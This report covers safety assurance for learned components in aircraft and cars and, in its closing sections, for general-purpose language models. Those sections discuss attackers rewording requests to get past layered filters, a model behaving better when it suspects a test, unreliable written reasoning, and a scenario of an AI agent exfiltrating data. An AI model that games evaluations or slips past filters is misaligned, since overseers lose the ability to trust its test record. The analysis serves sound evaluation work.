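Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much a second analysis adds to confidence in a claim. Suppose a series of tests would justify 90 per cent confidence if the assumptions behind the tests were true, for example that the test inputs resemble real use. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumptions are false, and the tests would then provide no support, the tests alone give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, confidence. A mathematical proof that the software meets its specification would make the claim certain if the specification were right. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the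 specification is wrong, the proof alone gives 90 per cent confidence.

| If one leg's assumption is false, chance that the other's is too | Two series of tests | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (independent) | 89.1 per cent | 98.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 85.5 per cent | 94.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

If the two assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing to the better leg. The values in the column for two series of tests cannot exceed 90 per cent, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat two valid series as no better than one. Combining tests and proof does better because each can make up for a different weakness in the other.

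*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses an argument that an AI system will not help people carry out cyberattacks, which depends on every one of its claims being true. Ten independent claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, would give only about 60 per cent confidence in the whole argument. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might give better results.

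### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model of how tests and a proof together support the claim that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The proof depends on the specification, and the tests depend on an "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each output is correct. An expert who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too, since the same misunderstanding could affect both.

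With one plausible set of beliefs and 4,602 failure-free tests, either leg alone leaves the expert with 12 per cent doubt about the claim, while both together leave 4.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4 per cent that the expert would get by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

With other beliefs, a successful proof can make the expert less confident:

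| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01 per cent |
| Successful proof | 96.59 per cent |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96 per cent |
| Both | 96.71 per cent |

Adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt almost ninetyfold, from 0.037 to 3.3 per cent, although the proof was favourable when it was the only evidence.

This happens because the expert did not expect the proof to succeed. In this example, the expert is almost sure that the specification is right but thinks that only about one system in a hundred is free of faults. If the specification is right, trying to prove a faulty system correct will almost always fail. If the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds under the model's pessimistic assumption.

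Among a million such systems, about 340 would have a wrong specification, and the proof would succeed for all of them. It would also succeed for about 8,500 of the remaining 999,660. The probability of a wrong specification therefore rises from 0.034 per cent before the proof to nearly 4 per cent once the proof succeeds.

The 10,006 tests do little to remove the suspicion that the specification is wrong. If it is wrong, the expert expects the oracle to be wrong too, and in the model a wrong oracle accepts every output. The expert also believes that most systems with a wrong specification fail far more often than the claim allows. When the proof is the only evidence, it mainly rules out unreliable systems with a correct specification. The tests have already ruled out most of those, so adding the proof mainly increases the suspicion about the specification.

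Tests alone can also reduce confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced it from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because such a long run without failures suggested that the oracle was missing them.

A favourable result can lower confidence if it is more likely under a faulty assumption than a sound one, and the faulty assumption also makes the system more likely to be dangerous. A second analysis can have this effect only if the first offers little protection against the same fault. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence, and suspect that their model does not allow one. They acknowledge that some beliefs in their examples may be unrealistic, and take no position on whether the effect occurs with real experts. Rechecking the specification still seems wise when a difficult proof succeeds unexpectedly.

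### Choosing a useful second analysis

Extra assurance can be expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that engineers spent 100 person-years on safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code in a Paris railway system. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that becoming one generally takes years of practice on large projects. A second analysis may be well worth the cost if it prevents one serious accident, but the money might be better spent on something else. In the example with the faulty drawings, a third team would find about one more hazard in a hundred, while checking the drawings against the aircraft could reveal up to nine.

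A second analysis can reduce safety if it gives false reassurance. If two teams share half their blind spots but a manager assumes they are independent, the manager will expect 4 hazards in 100 to remain instead of the actual 10. If the manager then cancels an inspection that would have found 8 of those 10, the aircraft may be less safe than it would have been with one analysis and the inspection.

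The best way to make a second analysis different is probably to give the analysts different information. They could inspect the aircraft itself, read incident reports or interview mechanics, instead of working from the first team's documents. It also helps if they finish their own list before seeing the other team's, and if they record doubts they cannot resolve. Leong and colleagues propose a checklist for finding causes a team might miss. It covers people, organisations, technology, processes, information and the environment, but they warn against relying on it too heavily.

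Changing the method is most useful when the new one addresses a known weakness in the first analysis. If the first analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly, a simulator study with ordinary crews would probably add more than a second fault tree with the same assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest choosing arguments whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together. But they expect that an argument that assumes less will usually need more evidence.

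Companies could also plant known flaws in a system description to estimate how much their teams' blind spots overlap. If each team found 16 of 20 planted flaws, and the second team missed three of the four that the first team missed, d would be about 75 per cent. Such a small test would give only a rough figure, and it would apply only to the kinds of flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

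## Applying the four practices to machine learning

An FMEA or a fault tree starts from a description of what each part should do. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions, often has no complete description. Engineers train a neural network to recognise pedestrians or runways because they cannot write adequate rules for doing so, and for the same reason they cannot list in advance the images it will get wrong. They can measure how often it errs on a set of test images, but this is not yet a failure rate.

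### From test errors to failures per hour

A test error is a share of images, while a safety target is usually a number of failures per hour. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to know how often the component must recognise something. Delseny and colleagues use the example of a detector that errs on one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, a car might meet one obstacle a minute, which gives

60 × 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻² failures per hour,

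or one failure about every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails 10⁻³ times per hour.

Both rates are far too high for a car. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. In the city, that would allow the detector to miss one obstacle in six billion. The best image classifiers are wrong on about one in a hundred photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, even when they are allowed five answers for each.

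Many missed obstacles do no harm, because the car passes them anyway or another safeguard works. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident probabilities for an automated car whose perception fails with a probability of 10⁻³. In one experiment, the probability of a serious accident reached 10⁻³ after 9,100 hours, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is much lower than the perception failure probability alone suggests, but it depends on the model's assumptions about traffic, and the paper describes a failure probability of 10⁻³ as very optimistic.

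The conversion also assumes that the road presents the same mix of obstacles as the test. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a trained network always gives the same answer for the same image. Its failures therefore look random only because the images vary, and its failure probability changes with the mix of images. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 9 per cent of the test images show night scenes, the test error is about 10⁻³. The same detector would have ten times that error in a taxi that works only at night.

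### Twelve images of one sign

A camera usually takes many images of an object as the vehicle approaches, so a single missed image need not matter. Pai works out how many the network may miss for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign:

1. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree leaves the sign detector 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
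2. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them.
3. The system therefore overlooks the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If p is the chance of missing it in any one image, and the images are independent, the probability is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
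4. For p = 0.1 the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. It reaches the limit at p = 0.124.

By this formula, a network that misses a tenth of all images would be good enough, and one that misses 2 per cent would overlook a sign with a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which seems low enough for preventing a catastrophe. An analyst should be suspicious of these results because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light within a few seconds. If dirt on the sign causes the network to miss it in one image, the network will probably miss it in the others too. If all 12 results always agreed, the system with the network that misses a tenth of images would overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

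Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirement and wants engineers to verify the system with realistic sequences. The assessment then depends mostly on that verification, because a network can meet the requirement for single images and still overlook far too many signs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system overlooks no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, engineers would need about 15,000 approaches to different signs without a failure.

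### How many test images are enough

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The main term of their bound is proportional to

√(VC/N),

where N is the number of training examples and VC measures how complicated a set of patterns the network can represent. For a network with a VC value of 10⁵, a margin of 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ examples. They called the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice, and noted that researchers had proved tighter bounds in some cases.

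The bound is so loose partly because it covers every function the network might have learned. Engineers who test one finished network on fresh images need far fewer. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the measured error lies within ε of the true one, except with probability δ, if the number of independent test images is at least

ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε².

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 10⁻³, this comes to about 26,400 images. A margin of 10⁻⁵ would require 38 billion images, which is still impractical but 26,000 times fewer than the older bound requires. If the network makes no errors in the test, the calculation given earlier for failure-free hours applies, and 300,000 images are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 10⁻⁵.

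Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It adds a margin to each of the network's answers, large enough that the answer will be right a chosen share of the time. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied it to two networks that draw a box around the runway in an aerial image. In a simple version with a 95 per cent guarantee, the method works as follows:

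1. Engineers set aside, say, 999 images that they did not use for training.
2. For each one, they measure how much the network's box would have to grow to contain the whole runway.
3. They sort these amounts from smallest to largest and take the 950th.
4. They enlarge every later box by that amount.

Once enlarged, a new box contains the runway with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever kind of network drew it. The method takes little effort, and a landing system can use the enlarged box as the area where the runway might be. But the guarantee is an average over all conditions, so the boxes could contain the runway 99 per cent of the time in good light and 60 per cent at dusk. The method also doesn't help when the network fails to find the runway, because there is no box to enlarge. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion would take about a billion images.

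All these methods assume that the test images are independent and come from the same mix as the images encountered in service. Three hundred thousand frames from a few hundred drives do not meet that condition. Better theorems have greatly reduced the number of test images needed, but they do not correct for a test set that lacks night scenes.

### Assuming that the network fails

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by how a model's errors compare with the risk allowed for the system. They do not give numerical boundaries, so the rates in this table are only illustrations, for a function that is allowed 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

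| Errors of the model | Illustration | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Much more frequent than the limit | 10⁻³ per hour | Add an independent safeguard that catches the errors |
| Similar to the limit | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | Control ordinary engineering faults too, so that both together stay within the limit |
| Much rarer than the limit | 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Apply the existing standards for engineering faults |

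The detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 belongs in the first row. Careful programming would not change that, because the errors come from what the network has learned.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the detector always fails. With 60 obstacles an hour, the safeguard must then miss no more than one in 600 million. If the analyst instead assumes that the detector catches 999 in 1,000, the safeguard may miss one in 600,000, provided the two fail independently. The first assumption avoids any argument about the detector's error rate, but it requires the safeguard's miss rate to be 1,000 times lower.

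Pairing a neural network with a separate safeguard can still make sense, because the safeguard can be much simpler than the network. Delseny and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a neural controller flies or drives in normal operation, and a decision block switches to a simpler controller when it detects an error. The simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. A car, for example, can use radar to stop for any solid object in its path without having to recognize pedestrians.

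A crude safeguard also stops for harmless things. Delseny and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and needless hard braking as major, so braking more readily reduces one hazard and increases the other. Stopping is clearly the safer choice for a robot arm fixed in place, but less clearly so for a car with a lorry behind it. Some tasks have no conventional safeguard, because engineers tend to use machine learning where nothing else works as well.

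People often serve as the safeguard. Pai's sign detector has a lenient target only because the pilots are also watching for signs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If pilots get used to the warning and watch for signs less carefully, the detector and the pilots are no longer independent protections.

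### Conditions that a network can distinguish

For a learned component, as for an automated car, engineers state the foreseeable conditions as an operational design domain (ODD). An ODD for a runway detector might require daylight, no fog and an aircraft close to the normal approach path. The system also needs a way to detect when it is operating outside these conditions.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a small network that finds runways. Their operational design domain (ODD) had four parts: a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft within a defined approach cone, a fully visible runway, and daylight with clear weather. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell within the cone, and they trained the network on those alone.

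One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The second checked whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges were within the range of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network after it processed the image. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images, which showed 79 new runways. The last column below is derived from their results.

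| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. A pilot using only the accepted results would still have received a wrong one more than one time in six. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, but the gains of monitors that rejected images at random would also add up in roughly this way.

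The network was small, the monitors were deliberately simple, and a result counted as wrong unless the predicted box overlapped closely with the true one. Better designs should improve on these results. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

They then degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The position monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft was still in the right place. In heavy fog, the image monitor caught 96 per cent of the errors but also needlessly rejected two-thirds of all images. With the strongest noise, it caught every error by rejecting every image. With a medium frosted-glass effect, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of the errors.

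People describe conditions in words such as "fog", but a network responds to patterns of pixels. A light haze that no pilot would call fog may cause errors, and a thick cloud behind the aircraft may make no difference. The engineers could add a limit on visibility to the ODD, but they would have to find out which measurable property of the scene predicts the network's errors, and there may not be a simple one. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into requirements for a network.

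Another approach is to check whether a network's outputs are consistent with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, where a receiver uses more satellites than it needs and looks for a signal that is inconsistent with the others. Here the network locates several points on the runway and estimates how uncertain each is. The system calculates the aircraft's position from these points and rejects the result if they are inconsistent. This should catch a single misplaced point, but if the network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, the points might all be consistent and the check would miss the error.

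### Retraining and old evidence

When developers find a new kind of error in a system already in service, they usually add examples of it to the training data and retrain the network. In conventional software, a programmer can often change one rule and trace which other parts the change affects. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so engineers cannot assume that its other behaviour has stayed the same.

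A lower average error rate can hide new faults. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 100,000 pedestrians in a test and the retrained one misses 50. If the old network recognised 30 of those 50, drivers who have learned where the old system was reliable may now be wrong. Comparing the two networks image by image would reveal these new misses.

Developers also use up test data. If a network fails on five of 300,000 test images, and they train it on those five and repeat the test, a perfect score is much weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, so they need new images. A company that retrained every month and ran a new test of this size each time would have to collect and label 3.6 million images a year.

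Hours in service raise the same problem, because strictly speaking the old network accumulated them. An assessor with good grounds for believing that the new network is no worse than the old one can reuse part of that record, using the calculation that carries a car's record from one city to another. The image-by-image comparison might provide those grounds.

Evidence can go out of date even if nobody retrains the network. Pai notes that the network's error rate will change if its inputs drift, for example when an airport changes its lighting or a new type of scooter becomes popular. EASA therefore suggests that regulators ask how a developer will detect drift, misuse and declining performance after deployment.

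### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a second network helps much less if it tends to miss the same pedestrians as the first. If each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and they fail independently, together they miss one in a million. If the second also misses 30 per cent of the pedestrians that the first misses, together they miss 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times as many. With that overlap, the rate in the city example falls only from 6 × 10⁻² to 1.8 × 10⁻² failures per hour.

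Delseny and colleagues suggest varying the training data, the type of model, the software framework, the sensors or the hardware, each of which protects against different faults. Using separate computers, for example, protects against a chip failure but not against a flaw in the network they both run. They consider it an open challenge to estimate how far such measures prevent shared failures, and they give no measured figures.

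Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong models would agree by chance a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

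Agreement on a wrong answer is particularly harmful in a voting system, because two models that make the same mistake outvote a third that is right. If their mistakes were different, all three models would disagree and the system could signal for help. These figures come from written questions and may not apply to runway or pedestrian detectors, but they fit Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

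Using different sensors looks more promising than using different networks with the same camera. Radar can detect a pedestrian hidden from every camera by the sun's glare. Engineers would still have to look for causes of failure that affect both systems, such as heavy snow or training labels produced by the same team.

### Standards in late 2026

Aviation's conventional software standard relies on good development practice and sets no limit on the error rate. A learned component makes some errors even when it is developed carefully, and Delseny and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the software standards of the time did not apply to such components. Regulators and standards bodies have been writing new material since then, but much of it is unfinished.

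EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, as NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

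EASA has also been developing technical guidance in a series of concept papers. It released a draft of the third issue in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), which adds networks that learn by trial and error and "advanced automation", where the human may be elsewhere or absent. Across the whole framework, EASA asks for evidence about the data, the network's behaviour on new and unusual inputs, the human role, and monitoring in service, and for this evidence to be linked to the safety assessment.

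The matching industry standard is behind schedule. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed the joint committee for it in 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's later *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and some supporting material as due in mid-2027.

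Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. Its main parts include safety requirements, data, safety analysis, testing, and measures during operation, according to slides by the consultancy exida (2025). BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* explains that the document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use in its safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, even where that AI affects the vehicle's safety.

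UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers automated vehicles as a whole. It requires a structured safety argument and indicators that would show during operation if one of the argument's assumptions is false. Such an indicator might have tested Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions. Officials at the United Nations are still drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft sorts the risks into six groups, including a poorly defined intended use and data that no longer match road conditions.

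All this gives developers a much better list of things to examine than they had in 2021, but the basic difficulty of converting a test error into a rate per hour remains. Pai found that EASA's guidance did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety target, and his own method relies on an independence assumption that he knows is false.

### General-purpose models

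The language models behind chatbots and software agents have no single intended function. The same model may write a letter, advise a patient and operate a company's computers, so there is no natural unit like "one obstacle" for converting its errors into an hourly rate.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that conventional probabilistic assessment is impractical for such systems. That assessment calculates total risk as

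R = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of each possible event and cᵢ is its consequence. Analysts must be able to list the events and estimate the frequencies, and neither is realistic for a new technology that faces attackers who adapt.

Suppose three filters each let through one harmful request in 100. If they work independently, one harmful request in a million gets past all three. That figure applies to requests chosen without regard to the filters. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it works and then publish the wording, after which the filters may fail every time.

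Gutfraind and Bier instead recommend strategies that do not need probabilities, from a catalogue of more than 100 that they collected from engineering, medicine, finance and other fields. Several correspond to practices in this report's earlier aircraft and nuclear examples. Developers can keep a safety margin when choosing training data, analyse a bounding case, layer different kinds of filters, or make the system hand over to a person when something looks wrong. The catalogue also includes strategies against opponents, such as deception and randomisation, which have no equivalent in the analysis of equipment such as pumps.

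The evidence for the catalogue is thin. In a project to reduce false statements by a language model connected to a knowledge base, reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project. Another 31 per cent were ones the team had already considered or used. This suggests that the catalogue helps people think of ideas, but the reviewers only rated how promising the strategies were and did not measure whether using them reduced false statements. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic methods may become more useful as data accumulate.

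Some AI developers already make pessimistic assumptions about what their models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Like the FAA's default probability of 1 for fog, this approach requires evidence from anyone who wants to assume the milder case.

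The pessimistic assumption covers only the model's capability. If the developer also assumes that its filters will stop nearly every dangerous request, the assessment may be as optimistic overall as one that assumes high failure rates but pilots who make no mistakes. The conditions of use are also hard to limit. A developer can prohibit weapons work, but a student and an attacker may ask the same question about a chemical reaction. Much of the foreseeable misuse depends on the user's intentions, which no monitor can determine from the text alone.

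### When a model may recognise a test

Tests of a pedestrian detector can be unrepresentative because the test images differ from those the detector processes in use. Tests of a language model can also be unrepresentative because the model may detect that it is being tested, for example because a task looks artificial, and behave differently.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test record is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. Suppose it does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests. That would normally rule out a rate of harmful behaviour above 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and they rule out only rates above about 7 per cent at the same confidence. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, for instance because they were the simplest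 tasks.

Such a result would not show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour, and the model might act the same way in service. But the evaluators cannot assume that it will, just as analysts cannot assume that two channels are independent because nobody has seen them fail together. More tests of the same kind would not help much. Evaluators could make the tests more realistic or study records of actual use. Either would bring their evidence closer to the service data that engineers rely on elsewhere.

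The model's written reasoning might provide a second line of evidence. That evidence would be less reliable if the model could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or could control what its written reasoning shows.

### Analysing the developer and reporting incidents

Some researchers analyse the developer's organisation as part of the system, because so much depends on the people who test, release and monitor a model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company's own software agent might smuggle data out. Mylius concludes that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Because he worked from a scenario on paper, the result does not show how many real hazards the method would find.

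The commands in such an analysis include managers' decisions to release or withdraw a model. A release could be unsafe if managers approve it before the evaluators finish, or if the released version differs from the one the evaluators tested. An order to withdraw the model could come too late if the monitoring staff see the warning signs but have no authority to act. A list of the model's wrong answers would not include these problems.

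Governments have begun to require the incident reports that developers would need in order to revise their safety assessments. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

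These reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed. They are less useful for estimating rates, because a user who receives dangerous advice may never learn that it was wrong, and because ten reports could come from a thousand risky uses or a billion. An airline knows how many hours its aircraft have flown, but the developer of a general-purpose model would first have to decide which uses to count.
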